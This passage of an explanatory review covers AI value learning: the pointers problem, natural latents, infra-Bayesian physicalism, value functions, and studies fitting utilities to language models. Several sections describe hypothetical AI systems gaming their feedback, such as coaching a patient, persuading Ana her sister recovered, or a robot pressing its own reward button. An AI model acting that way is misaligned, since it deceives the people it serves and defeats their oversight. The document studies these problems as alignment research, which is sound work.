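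Demski adds that the correlation must be robust. If the machine lowers the score by coaching Ana's sister to give cheerful answers, the score is no longer evidence, so the probability of depression stays at 0.3 and the low score is worth −3. The score must also track whether her sister is depressed in Ana's sense of the word, because a machine that made its score agree with Ana's opinion could succeed by convincing her that her sister had recovered.

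One commenter, who had reached a similar position independently, thought every approach would have to use this idea at some level, because a person's values make sense only in terms of her own beliefs. That is the proposal's main strength, but the proposal depends on people judging well which models to trust. If depression isn't a single hidden condition, there may be no independent fact for the score to match, and Demski accepts that people would then decide what counts as a more accurate model of it.

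He also allows that an AI might not need to track depression at all. On reflection, people might prefer to drop the concept and have the AI work directly on sleep, friendship and the rest.

### Care that develops in training

Demski described part of the pointers problem as the question of how to specify a loss function (a measure of error that training is meant to reduce) for learning human values. Turner thought this was the wrong question and asked instead how to train an AI whose thinking reliably develops into caring about people, in whatever form its learned concepts allow, even if it has no concept of a person.

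Turner suggested thinking about how he would help someone from an uncontacted tribe who asked for help but shared few of his concepts. He also doubted that people work out what others want by fitting utility functions to their behaviour. He thought they probably learn to recognise other people's values and feelings because this is a simple way to make sense of their experience, and they can reuse what they know about themselves. This would explain why nobody seriously considers that a friend who keeps buying ice cream might hate it and choose badly. Armstrong and Mindermann showed that behaviour alone can't rule this out, but on Turner's account people also draw on their knowledge of themselves.

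Some of the disagreement turned out to be about words. Demski had written that a machine needs people's prior knowledge of what others are like, and Turner preferred the term "inductive biases", meaning the features of a learning system that make it favour some conclusions over others. Demski accepted the term, and Turner agreed that they no longer differed on the point.

Demski and Turner differed about what to teach first. Demski would begin by getting the system to understand that its task is to learn human values, because it could then help correct later mistakes. He was pessimistic about teaching the values directly, partly because he imagined people arguing over which ones to choose. Turner accepted that the direct approach is harder to correct, but wasn't sure that it is harder overall. He considered "Do right by humans, whatever humans turn out to be" an unusual thing to value, whereas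 he himself values people having plenty of resources and the freedom to use them wisely.

Demski's main worry about training applies to almost any kind of feedback. If clinicians rate a machine's work with 1,000 patients and are right about 990 of them, a machine that tries to cure depression will match 990 of the ratings, while one that tries to get good ratings can match them all. Training based only on results therefore slightly favours the wrong machine. Demski thinks people could compensate by also giving feedback on how the machine reasons. Turner replied that the worry didn't seem relevant to systems that don't end up caring about reward. That may be true, but Demski's point is that the feedback itself can't ensure that a system turns out this way.

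Turner's version of the question has the advantage that nobody needs to translate Ana's utility function before training begins. But her designers still need to know whether the values that emerge are close enough to hers. When Turner asked whether the human reward system ever specifies, in every relevant respect, the values that people end up with, Wentworth replied that we have to know what values we want the finished system to have, whatever method we use to produce them.

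### Concepts that survive translation

Wentworth thinks some concepts should be easy to match because they capture real patterns. An alien with a very different model of the world could still notice that it can learn about other trees by examining one. *Natural Latents* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2025) formalizes this idea in a theorem about when one agent can be sure that another agent's concepts contain her own.

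Suppose Alice and Bob each look at two leaves from the same tree, which is either an oak or a birch. Alice's latent variable is the species, and it meets two conditions:

- **Mediation.** Once she knows the species, one leaf tells her nothing more about the other.
- **Redundancy.** Either leaf alone is enough to tell her the species.

Wentworth and Lorell call a latent variable that meets both conditions a natural latent. They assume that Alice and Bob assign the same probabilities to what the leaves will look like, and that Bob's latent variable, whatever it is, also satisfies mediation. They prove that Alice can then be certain that Bob's variable determines hers if and only if hers is a natural latent.

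To see why a natural latent is enough, suppose that Bob's variable gave the tree even chances of being an oak or a birch. By mediation, the two leaves would be independent given his variable, so he would expect one oak leaf and one birch leaf half the time. But two leaves from the same tree always match, so his variable must determine the species. It may also contain much more, such as the tree's entire genetic code, but Alice's concept can still be calculated from it.

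The proof in the other direction is shorter. Bob could choose the first leaf as his latent variable. This satisfies mediation, because once he knows the first leaf, he can learn nothing more about it from the second. For Alice to be certain that any variable Bob might choose determines hers, the first leaf must therefore determine hers. By the same reasoning, so must the second, which gives the redundancy condition. It follows that if Alice and Bob both use natural latents for the same observations, each can calculate the other's.

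The theorem still holds approximately when its conditions hold only approximately. In Wentworth and Lorell's example, Carol tosses a coin of unknown bias 1,000 times and then another 1,000 times. The two batches nearly always have the same majority, heads or tails, so either batch nearly determines the majority in the other. The remaining uncertainty averages 0.058 bits, where one bit is the uncertainty in a single fair toss. The theorem guarantees that knowing the coin's bias leaves at most about 0.12 bits of uncertainty about the majority.

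### Where the guarantee runs out

Many sets of observations have no natural latent. Suppose a disease sometimes turns a tree's leaves yellow. Knowing that the tree is an oak no longer makes the two leaves independent, because a yellow leaf suggests disease, which makes the other leaf more likely to be yellow. If Alice adds the disease to her latent variable, she restores mediation but loses redundancy, since she can't tell from one leaf whether the tree is diseased. She might do better with two large bags of leaves instead of two single leaves. Wentworth and Lorell similarly recommend treating 1,000 rolls of a die as two batches of 500.

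Depression fails the redundancy condition badly in Ana's example. If s₁ and s₂ are equally common, the probability of depression in the first case is 0.3 before she sees either pattern, which gives 0.88 bits of uncertainty. Seeing the pattern reduces this to 0.85 bits on average, but the redundancy condition requires it to fall nearly to zero. So a machine could account for all the symptoms with variables from which nobody could recover D.

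Months of detailed observation might bring D much closer to being a natural latent. But if depression is a network of problems that reinforce each other, the whole pattern of symptoms may connect one month to the next, with no simpler fact behind it. The guarantee is also weakest where hidden facts matter most to people. If a forger can write cheerful letters in her sister's name, the letters don't determine whether the sister is happy.

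Another difficulty is the assumption that both agents make the same predictions, since people want help from an AI partly because it predicts better than they do. Wentworth and Lorell require agreement only about the two observations in question, so Ana and the machine can disagree about everything else. But they still have to find a part of the world where they agree and where the concept Ana cares about shows up clearly.

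Even then, the theorem guarantees that a translation exists but doesn't identify it. Wentworth and Lorell say the agents must still do the hard work of finding out which words refer to which natural latents. Wentworth pointed out the same problem to the commenter who wanted to describe concepts to an AI in English.

The theory was still developing in 2026. The theorem above concerns "deterministic" natural latents, which each observation determines on its own. A "stochastic" natural latent meets a weaker redundancy condition, under which someone who has one observation learns nothing more about the latent from the other. One commenter gives the example of a bathroom's temperature. A foggy mirror and goose pimples are both evidence about it, and if they depend on it in the same way, someone who has seen the mirror learns nothing more about the temperature from her skin, though she still doesn't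 know it exactly.

In August 2025, Wentworth and Lorell published *(∃ Stochastic Natural Latent) Implies (∃ Deterministic Natural Latent)*, where ∃ means "there exists". It gave a proof that whenever there is a stochastic natural latent, there is also a deterministic one, at least approximately. In the bathroom example, the deterministic latent would be whether the temperature is in the range that fogs the mirror. Wentworth and Lorell later added a note saying that one step of the proof was invalid and that they couldn't repair it. They announced a new proof a year later. The translation theorem doesn't rely on this result, so the error doesn't affect it. Even a correct proof would be of only limited help with values, because Ana might care about the exact temperature, and the guarantee would cover only whether it is in the fogging range.

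It is also unclear whether the theory applies to the concepts that matter most. *A Test Suite for Concepts*, a post from June 2026, points out that Wentworth and Lorell repeatedly discuss gases, dogs, teacups and trees, but very rarely friendship, loyalty, beauty or goodness. It proposes testing the mathematics on a list of concepts that includes a particular ball, oranges, a fictitious dog called Fido, monogamy and consciousness. These tests are future work, so the post doesn't establish whether monogamy or consciousness is a natural latent.

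Commenters on the post suggested harder cases. One doubted that "chair" is a natural concept, because rocking chairs, stools and aeroplane seats have little in common except that one person can sit on them. Another noted that people hesitate to call an army's ambush dishonest, even though it deceives the enemy. The commenter thought this was because disapproval is part of what "dishonest" means. If so, a machine would need to know a good deal about human values before it could identify dishonesty, so it couldn't use that concept as a neutral starting point for learning those values.

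### Keeping the utility function

Vanessa Kosoy, the reviewer who thought Demski's post offered only a hint of a solution, argues that Jeffrey-Bolker theory is neither sufficient nor necessary for solving the ontology problem. Before calling it sufficient, she would want the missing details and a proof that an agent built this way would behave well. The depression example supports her, because Jeffrey's theory correctly turns Ana's probabilities into values for s₁ and s₂ but can't supply the probabilities.

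She calls it unnecessary because her rival theory, infra-Bayesian physicalism, keeps the utility function. An infra-Bayesian agent has a set of probability distributions instead of a single one, and judges each plan by its lowest expected utility across the set. In the physicalist version, utility depends on which computations the universe is running. If a mind is a computation, it can be the same mind whether physics describes the world with particles or fields, so the utility function still has its inputs when the theory of physics changes.

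Kosoy names the "monotonicity principle" as the theory's main caveat. It requires that running an additional computation never makes things worse by the agent's standards. This is a serious problem for representing human values, because the agent could value a happy mind more than a depressed one but could never prefer that a miserable mind had not come into existence. Many people think that some lives contain so much suffering that it would be better if they had never begun. Kosoy claims only that the theory shows utility functions are compatible with a solution, and she has said it is unclear whether we can reasonably apply the theory to people.

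She has also sketched a less radical approach, in which the person's utility function covers the states of a simple model that never changes. In Ana's case the model could have two states, "depressed" and "not depressed", and say very little about what leads from one to the other. The agent then considers many detailed hypotheses about the world, each with its own rule for assigning every detailed state to one of the two simple ones. One hypothesis might describe sleep, friendship and their effects on each other, and count a certain range of patterns as depression. If r is the utility of a simple state and ι is the hypothesis's rule, the utility of a detailed state s is

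U(s) = r(ι(s)).

This has the same form as Ana's utility function for trees, except that nobody has to choose a single detector in advance. The agent can be uncertain about the rule as well as the facts, and can learn new physics without revising what it values. But it must always interpret the world in terms of the same simple model, which would be awkward if Ana stopped believing that depression is a single condition.

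Kosoy agrees with Demski that an AI serving Ana should use her prior beliefs as well as her utility function. Kosoy says such an AI could still do better than Ana because it can have different ways to observe and act, including access to a computer, which would let it consider hypotheses too complicated for Ana to work out.

She leaves open what happens when two hypotheses predict exactly the same observations but interpret them differently. One might count s₁ as depression while the other doesn't. No further evidence could decide between them, so the expected utility of s₁ would depend on Ana's prior probability for each. If Ana gives the first a probability of 0.2, s₁ is worth −2, and if she gives it 0.5, s₁ is worth −5.

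## Expected values in trained AI systems

Much of the argument between Demski, Wentworth and Kosoy is about agents that nobody has built. But many existing AI systems estimate how well things will go from their current situation. These estimates are a limited kind of expected value, and researchers have recently tried to measure something similar in language models.

### Rewards and value functions

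In reinforcement learning, a system receives a reward at each step, and its value function predicts the total still to come from each situation. Suppose a robot in Ana's hall is about to fetch her some tea. Moving to the kitchen drains its battery, which brings a reward of −1. In the kitchen it earns 10 if the kettle works and nothing if the kettle is broken, and the probability that it works is 0.8. Then

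value of the kitchen = 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 0 = 8

value of the hall = −1 + 8 = 7.

The hall has a high value even though the reward for leaving it is negative. In Demski's example of the reverse, a system is rewarded for being high up. The top of a slide brings a high reward but has a low value, because the system will soon be at the bottom.

A program can find these values with a method called value iteration. It starts with an estimate of 0 for every situation. In each round, it replaces every estimate with the expected reward for the next step plus the previous estimate for wherever that step leads.

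| Round | Hall | Kitchen |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | −1 | 8 |
| 2 | 7 | 8 |
| 3 | 7 | 8 |

In an online discussion with Steven Byrnes, who studies how brain-like AI might work and how to make it safe, Demski said that he had come to think of value functions in Jeffrey-Bolker terms. In these terms, the value of a situation is the expected utility of the event "I wind up in this specific situation", provided that value iteration has finished. The condition is needed because the first round gives the hall a value of −1, which is not what the robot should expect from there. The utility must also count only future reward. If it is the robot's total reward for the whole trip, reaching the kitchen is worth 7, because that total includes the negative reward from the journey.

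Demski added that Jeffrey-Bolker theory lets an agent represent the values of many more events. While the robot is in the hall, for example, "the kettle works" is worth −1 + 10 = 9 and "the kettle is broken" is worth −1, though neither is a place the robot can be. Weighted by their probabilities, these values average to 7, as the averaging rule requires. A designer could get the same numbers from an ordinary value function by including the kettle's condition in the description of each situation, but would then have to include everything else that might matter.

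### Planning with learned concepts

The robot's designer supplied the situations "hall" and "kitchen", but more advanced systems learn their own. DeepMind's MuZero, introduced in 2019, learned to play Go, chess and a range of video games without being given their rules. It converts what it observes into a list of numbers called a hidden state, and learns to predict how its actions will change that state. It plans by simulating how different sequences of moves would change the hidden state, then comparing the rewards and values it predicts for each. The hidden states only need to help MuZero predict rewards, values and good moves, so they don't have to match positions on a board.

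Danijar Hafner and colleagues began a related series of systems, called Dreamer, in the same year. Dreamer's hidden states must also contain enough information to reconstruct its input images. It trains on sequences of these states that it generates itself, and learns a value function for them. The third version learned to collect diamonds in the game Minecraft without human examples. Dreamer 4, from 2025, also collected diamonds, after learning only from recordings of play.

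These systems support Demski's claim that an agent can attach values to concepts it has learned, without anyone choosing a low-level description of its world. But the values still come from the reward. Suppose two copies of Dreamer learn the same model of a forest, but one is rewarded for every tree it plants and the other for every tree it cuts down. They will have the same concept of a tree but opposite preferences about trees.

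Byrnes similarly says that someone can like football only because she has learned the concept of football. She might enjoy a pattern she has never thought of if she came across it, but she can't yet like it or plan to bring it about. She can also like the idea that the universe is infinite, which no simple reward signal could assess. One commenter added that people can come to value more things by thinking. For example, someone who has played another sport can imagine football and form an opinion of it.

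Demski doubted that a neural network would assign a separate value to every concept. He thought the network would more likely calculate one value from its whole internal state. Byrnes accepted this and suggested the weaker claim that "she is differentiating both sides of the equation" could have a different value from "she is writing down a bunch of funny symbols", even if both descriptions came from the same camera image.

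Because of Demski's point, these systems follow Jeffrey's theory only in part. MuZero assigns a value to each hidden state but not to an event such as "there is a tree here", and anyone who tried to calculate the event's value would face the pointers problem again.

### A utility function under repeated editing

Byrnes expects an advanced AI might combine a learned model of the world, a planner and a value function, with a separate program that calculates rewards. The agent would use its current value function to choose between plans. Byrnes says the value function then plays the role of a utility function, "albeit messier", and the reward acts like an occasional outside edit to it. When the agent does something bad, the training program looks for whatever in the value function motivated the action and lowers the value assigned to it.

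The program may lower the wrong value after a bad reward. Suppose Ana's robot wakes her at three in the morning with a cup of tea, and she gives it a reward of −10. The program could lower the value of making tea, of making tea at night, of waking Ana, or of going near her. Any of these edits would account for the bad reward, but they would lead to very different behaviour the next day. Byrnes thinks many such edits might eventually produce the right values, but he doesn't expect this to happen reliably.

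The two researchers also discussed wireheading, in which an agent takes control of its reward signal instead of doing what the signal is meant to encourage. Demski had warned that an agent that learns to predict its reward and then aims for it has a reason to wirehead. He said that learning the reward function was likely to cause problems, but so was writing it by hand. Byrnes replied that his agent would judge a plan to seize the reward signal by its current values, which might not favour the plan. He compared this to people, only some of whom are hedonists. Demski found this reasonable, but thought it would be hard to give the agent evidence that ruled out wireheading or other unintended interpretations of its feedback.

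If Ana rewards a robot by pressing a button whenever it brings her tea, the robot may come to value either bringing her tea or having the button pressed.

| Event | Value if tea matters | Value if the button matters |
|---|---|---|
| Tea arrives and Ana presses the button | 10 | 10 |
| No tea arrives and nobody presses the button | 0 | 0 |
| Tea arrives and nobody presses the button | 10 | 0 |
| No tea arrives and the robot presses the button | 0 | 10 |

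In ordinary training, only the first two events happen, and they fit both interpretations. The other two would not help Ana teach the robot to value tea, because they fit the second interpretation. If she leaves the button alone when tea arrives, the robot gets no reward, and if the robot presses the button itself, it gets the reward. Demski therefore hesitated to make rewards the only kind of feedback. Byrnes sympathised, but was unsure how to put the alternatives into practice, and said he had set out to state the problem rather than solve it.

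If an agent assigned values to events, Ana could tell it directly that tea without a button press is worth 10. This would help only if the agent treated her statement as evidence about what matters, rather than as another signal to obtain.

Demski and Byrnes also disagreed about how accurate a value function needs to be. In standard reinforcement learning, a value function is correct if it matches the result of value iteration for a given reward and model of the world. Demski wanted its estimates to be reliable for all events, with almost no chance of a catastrophic error, because accuracy on average is not enough. If a value function is off by 1 for 999 plans and overrates one disastrous plan by 1,000, its average error is only about 2, but an agent looking for the best plan may well choose that one.

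Byrnes proposed an easier target, an agent that does nothing whenever its best plan has a value below zero. Its designers would only need to ensure that every catastrophic plan had a negative value, though they would have to avoid using the agent where delay could itself be dangerous. Even this safeguard might not last if the agent's concepts changed. Byrnes imagines an AI that has been helpful for seven years and then becomes convinced by a philosophy book that everything is conscious. When it restates its values in its new terms, it may no longer put human lives above those of ants.

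### Fitting utilities to language models

Researchers can ask a large language model which of two things it would prefer, even though nobody writes a value function for its general opinions. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) did this in *Utility Engineering* with 500 short descriptions, such as "You receive a kayak" and "Global poverty rates decline by 10%". They tested 18 open-source models and 5 proprietary ones, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and models from the Llama and Qwen families.

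Each question gave the model two options and required it to answer "A" or "B". The researchers generally asked each question ten times and also reversed the order of the options. After each round of questions, they concentrated on pairs whose estimated utilities were close together and on descriptions they had not yet compared often, rather than comparing every possible pair.

They then fitted a utility to each description with a Thurstonian model, which treats a utility as a quantity that varies randomly around an average. If x has average utility μₓ and standard deviation σₓ, and y has μᵧ and σᵧ, then

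P(the model chooses x over y) = Φ((μₓ − μᵧ) / √(σₓ² + σᵧ²)),

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z. For example, if the averages are 1 and 0 and both standard deviations are 0.5, the model should choose x about 92 per cent of the time. The researchers tested the fitted utilities on choices they had not used in the fitting.

The fitted utilities predicted these choices better for larger models. Larger models also answered more decisively and had fewer preference cycles, in which a model prefers x to y, y to z and z to x. In the largest models, fewer than 1 per cent of random triples formed a cycle. Mazeika and colleagues could also predict the utilities from the models' internal activity, and for larger models these predictions came close to the accuracy of the fitted utilities. This shows that the models contain this information, but not that they use it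 to make decisions.

The 500 descriptions that Mazeika and colleagues call outcomes are events, not complete worlds. "You receive a kayak," for example, leaves open whether you live near water or already own one. The number the researchers fitted to each description therefore resembles V. They also asked the model to treat the two options as "observations about the state of the world" and to choose between the states those options imply, which is close to asking which piece of news would be better.

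The experiments on lotteries support this interpretation. In some, the description gave the probabilities, as in a 50 per cent chance of $100 and a 50 per cent chance of nothing. In others, the model had to supply them. For example, the researchers compared the utility of "A Democrat wins the U.S. presidency in 2028" with the average utility of wins by individual candidates. This is an instance of Jeffrey's averaging rule. If a win by one candidate is worth 1, a win by the only other is worth −0.5, and the first has a 0.6 chance of being the winner if a Democrat wins, the event should be worth

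0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × (−0.5) = 0.4.

If the chance were 0.3 instead, the lottery should be worth −0.05. For both kinds of lottery, the gap between a lottery's utility and the average utility of its outcomes was smaller in more capable models. When the models had to supply the probabilities, this gap had a correlation of −0.68 with their scores on MMLU, a test of general knowledge.

These results also make the distances between the fitted utilities more credible. The Thurstonian model infers distances from how consistently an AI system chooses, but a system may always pick $11 over $10 even if the extra dollar adds very little utility. If the fitted distances correctly predict how the system ranks lotteries, they probably measure more than consistency.

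Mazeika and colleagues also looked for value functions. They wrote 20 short scenarios, each with two possible starting points and two possible endings. One starting point might lead to the good ending 70 per cent of the time and the other 20 per cent. If the good ending is worth 10 and the bad one 0, the starting points should be worth 7 and 2. Larger models' utilities fitted this kind of pattern more closely. The fit was much worse when the researchers substituted unrealistic probabilities, for example by making hard work reduce the chance of a promotion. So a model's utility for working hard seems to depend partly on the outcomes it predicts from hard work, as an expected value should.

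This falls far short of showing that language models follow Jeffrey's theory. The researchers fitted numbers to a list of events, but did not test whether the models' preferences were consistent across all the ways of combining those events with "and", "or" and "not". Even a complete ranking would not determine how much of each number came from belief and how much from value.

### How stable the numbers are

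Mazeika and colleagues checked whether small changes to their questions affected the results for GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini. They translated the questions into six other languages, rephrased them, added typing errors, relabelled the options and put long stretches of software code before the questions. The utilities from the different versions were highly correlated.

The order of the options mattered more. When GPT-4o had no clear preference, it tended to answer "A" whichever option came first, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet strongly favoured "B". The researchers think the models do this to express indifference when they have to choose, so the researchers averaged the answers over both orders. This turns a habit of answering "A" into an even split, and the resulting utilities predicted other choices much better.

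The most widely discussed finding of *Utility Engineering*, that GPT-4o seemed willing to trade roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life, came from prompts that forced the model to choose. *Randomness, Not Representation* (Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) tested whether the finding depended on forcing a choice by asking GPT-4o to compare lives in every pair of the 11 countries in the original analysis, in both orders. The model's ratings again favoured some countries over others on a four-point scale with no neutral answer, but it chose "No preference" every time on a five-point scale that included that option.

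Khan and colleagues conclude that a model's answers are largely constructed in response to how researchers ask for them. But they presented the options in both orders, so a habit of choosing the first option can't explain the ranking they found on the four-point scale. GPT-4o may have had a slight tendency to favour some countries that appeared only when it could not avoid the question. It may also have learned that "no preference" is the proper answer. The experiment doesn't show which answer would better predict what GPT-4o would do if lives depended on it. The researchers also averaged ratings instead of calculating exchange rates, so they did not repeat the original analysis exactly.

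Their other experiments found unstable responses to questions unrelated to saving lives. They asked five models to choose between cover letters that expressed different cultural values, such as individualism and collectivism. Asking for an explanation before the rating significantly changed the ratings on three of the six cultural dimensions. In a separate survey of opinions, reversing the order of the answers or asking for a number instead of words often changed a model's answers by more than the typical difference between countries.

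Some of the instability may arise because the models have no settled preference. Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Gap*, asked 24 models to compare 16 values, such as truthfulness and privacy, and allowed them to answer "Equal Preference" or "Depends". The models gave one of these answers in 48.2 to 100 per cent of cases. The researchers then compared each model's ranking of the values with the ranking implied by its choices in 3,000 dilemmas.

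The result depended on whether the models could decline to choose. When Llama 3.1 405B had to choose every time, the correlation between its two rankings was about 0.2. It rose to about 0.7 when the model could decline to compare values in the abstract but still had to choose in the dilemmas. When models could also decline to choose in the dilemmas, the correlation fell to around zero or below for many of them, because few definite choices remained. A single list of utilities doesn't show where a model would decline to choose. Jeffrey's theory allows such gaps in a ranking if the agent could fill them consistently, but forcing a model to answer doesn't show that it could.

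### Preferences that do not motivate

Even a stable ranking may have little effect on what a model does, though Mazeika and colleagues found some connection between rankings and behaviour. When they asked open questions, such as which painting a model would save from a museum fire, the largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility more than 60 per cent of the time.

Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, tested whether models' preferences affect the quality of their work. They first fitted utilities for seven newer models, including GPT-5.4 mini and DeepSeek V3.2, in four areas, including government policies and saving the lives of different animals. The utilities predicted 94.4 per cent of the choices left out of the fitting. They then asked each model to write essays, summaries of grant proposals, reports on technical failures and translations.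 The instructions said that if the work won a competition, a sponsor would pay for a particular outcome, which the model had ranked high in one version of the instructions and low in the other. Other language models judged the work without knowing which version had produced it.

| Comparison | How often the judges preferred the first |
|---|---|
| High-ranked outcome against low-ranked outcome | 51.2% |
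| Strong encouragement against none | 76.8% |
| "World-class" writer against "skilled" writer | 61.2% |
| Harmful outcome against no outcome | 40.5% |

The first result is indistinguishable from chance. The others show that the models could do better or worse work and that the judges could tell the difference. The last result also makes it less likely that the models ignored what the sponsor would pay for, since they did worse when the money would go to a harmful cause. The harmful causes were ones the researchers expected models to have learned to avoid, not ones the models had ranked low.

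The fitted utilities may therefore describe which outcomes a model ranks as good news without describing any goal that guides its actions. This gap is bigger than the one between good news and good decisions in Jeffrey's theory, because Ana's values still helped her choose once she considered causes. In these experiments, the models' rankings had no detectable effect on their work, although the rankings might affect other kinds of decision.

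### Measuring beliefs and values together

Researchers can learn more from a model's choices if they also ask for its probabilities. Suppose a model raises an alarm whenever it puts the probability of a fire at 0.2 or more. At exactly 0.2, raising the alarm and staying silent should be equally good, so

0.2 × (cost of missing a fire) = 0.8 × (cost of a false alarm).

The model is acting as though missing a fire is four times as bad as a false alarm. But this ratio is right only if the model acts on the probability it reports. If it reports 0.2 but acts as though the probability were 0.4, the ratio is only 1.5.

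*Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?* (2026) compares the probabilities models gave when asked an ordinary question with those they gave after reading how bad each mistake would be. The probabilities from the ordinary question did better on one test of how useful they were for understanding the models' decisions, and results on a second test were mixed. The two sets of probabilities implied broadly similar utilities, with the largest differences for Llama and DeepSeek models.

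*Training Language Models To Be Coherent Decision-Makers* (2026) keeps beliefs and values apart by asking for the probability of an event in a separate conversation that doesn't mention any actions or payoffs. It does this five times and averages the answers. It then sets decisions in which the payoffs are known, and presents the same choice in several forms. With a threshold of 0.25, for example, a model might have to decide whether to

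- pay 100 to prevent a loss of 400,
- pay 100 for insurance that pays out 400, or
- stake 100 on a bet that would win 300.

A model that only maximises expected payoff should accept all of these offers if it assigns the event a probability above 0.25, and refuse them all if it assigns one below. A model that gives a probability of 0.4 but buys the insurance and refuses the bet is either using a different probability or responding to something other than the stated payoffs. This test is stricter than fitting one number to each description, because the researchers can compare the model's choices with a probability they measured separately.

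A related problem arises when a language model has to represent someone else's values. For example, Ana might describe the flat she wants, and a program could use a language model to turn her description into numbers. *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent* (2026) examines whether a single stable utility, measured in dollars, could produce the average judgements that models give in such systems. If it could, and one flat was worth $300 a month more to Ana than a second, which was worth $200 more than a third, then the first would have to be worth $500 more than the third. The paper finds that the judgements are not consistent. Such a system may therefore give Ana bad advice because of how the model turned her words into numbers, even if her own preferences are coherent.

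### Whether the concepts match

All these experiments describe events in ordinary language and assume that the model understands the descriptions much as a person would. There is some evidence for this assumption for everyday objects. In a 2025 study, Changde Du and colleagues repeatedly gave language models, including one that could process images, three objects at a time and had them pick the odd one out. They collected 4.7 million judgements, covering 1,854 objects, and found that 66 underlying dimensions could account for them. People could interpret many of the dimensions, and the objects formed groups similar to those in human judgements. The researchers concluded that the models' concepts shared important features with human ones but were not identical to them.

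This makes it more plausible that an AI could have a concept of a tree close to Ana's. But a model can pick a bus as the odd one out beside an oak and a birch, as she would, and still differ from her on whether a grove of aspens is one tree or several thousand. The study also covered only objects, not happiness, depression or friendship.

One commenter in another discussion argued that language models already understand well the values people express in words, and that training only has to give those values priority. Another replied that predicting what people say they value is different from identifying what they want, and that we have no direct record of their wants to train on.

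Comparisons with people give reason for caution even about models' answers to questions. Khan and colleagues asked models to answer 180 survey questions as people from each of 15 countries would. On average, the models' answers differed from real people's answers 6.14 times as much as different countries' answers differed from each other. Better instructions reduced this ratio to 1.94, so people from another country were still a better guide to a country's opinions than the models were.

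Mazeika and colleagues had more success when they trained a small Llama model to share the preferences of a citizens' assembly. Its agreement with the majority rose from 73.2 to 90.6 per cent on questions it had not seen in training. But a larger language model simulated the citizens from US census profiles. This shows that training can transfer preferences from one model to another, but both models may share the same mistakes about people. To test whether a model's expected values match Ana's, researchers would need her probabilities and values for the same events, including events where her concepts differ from the model's.
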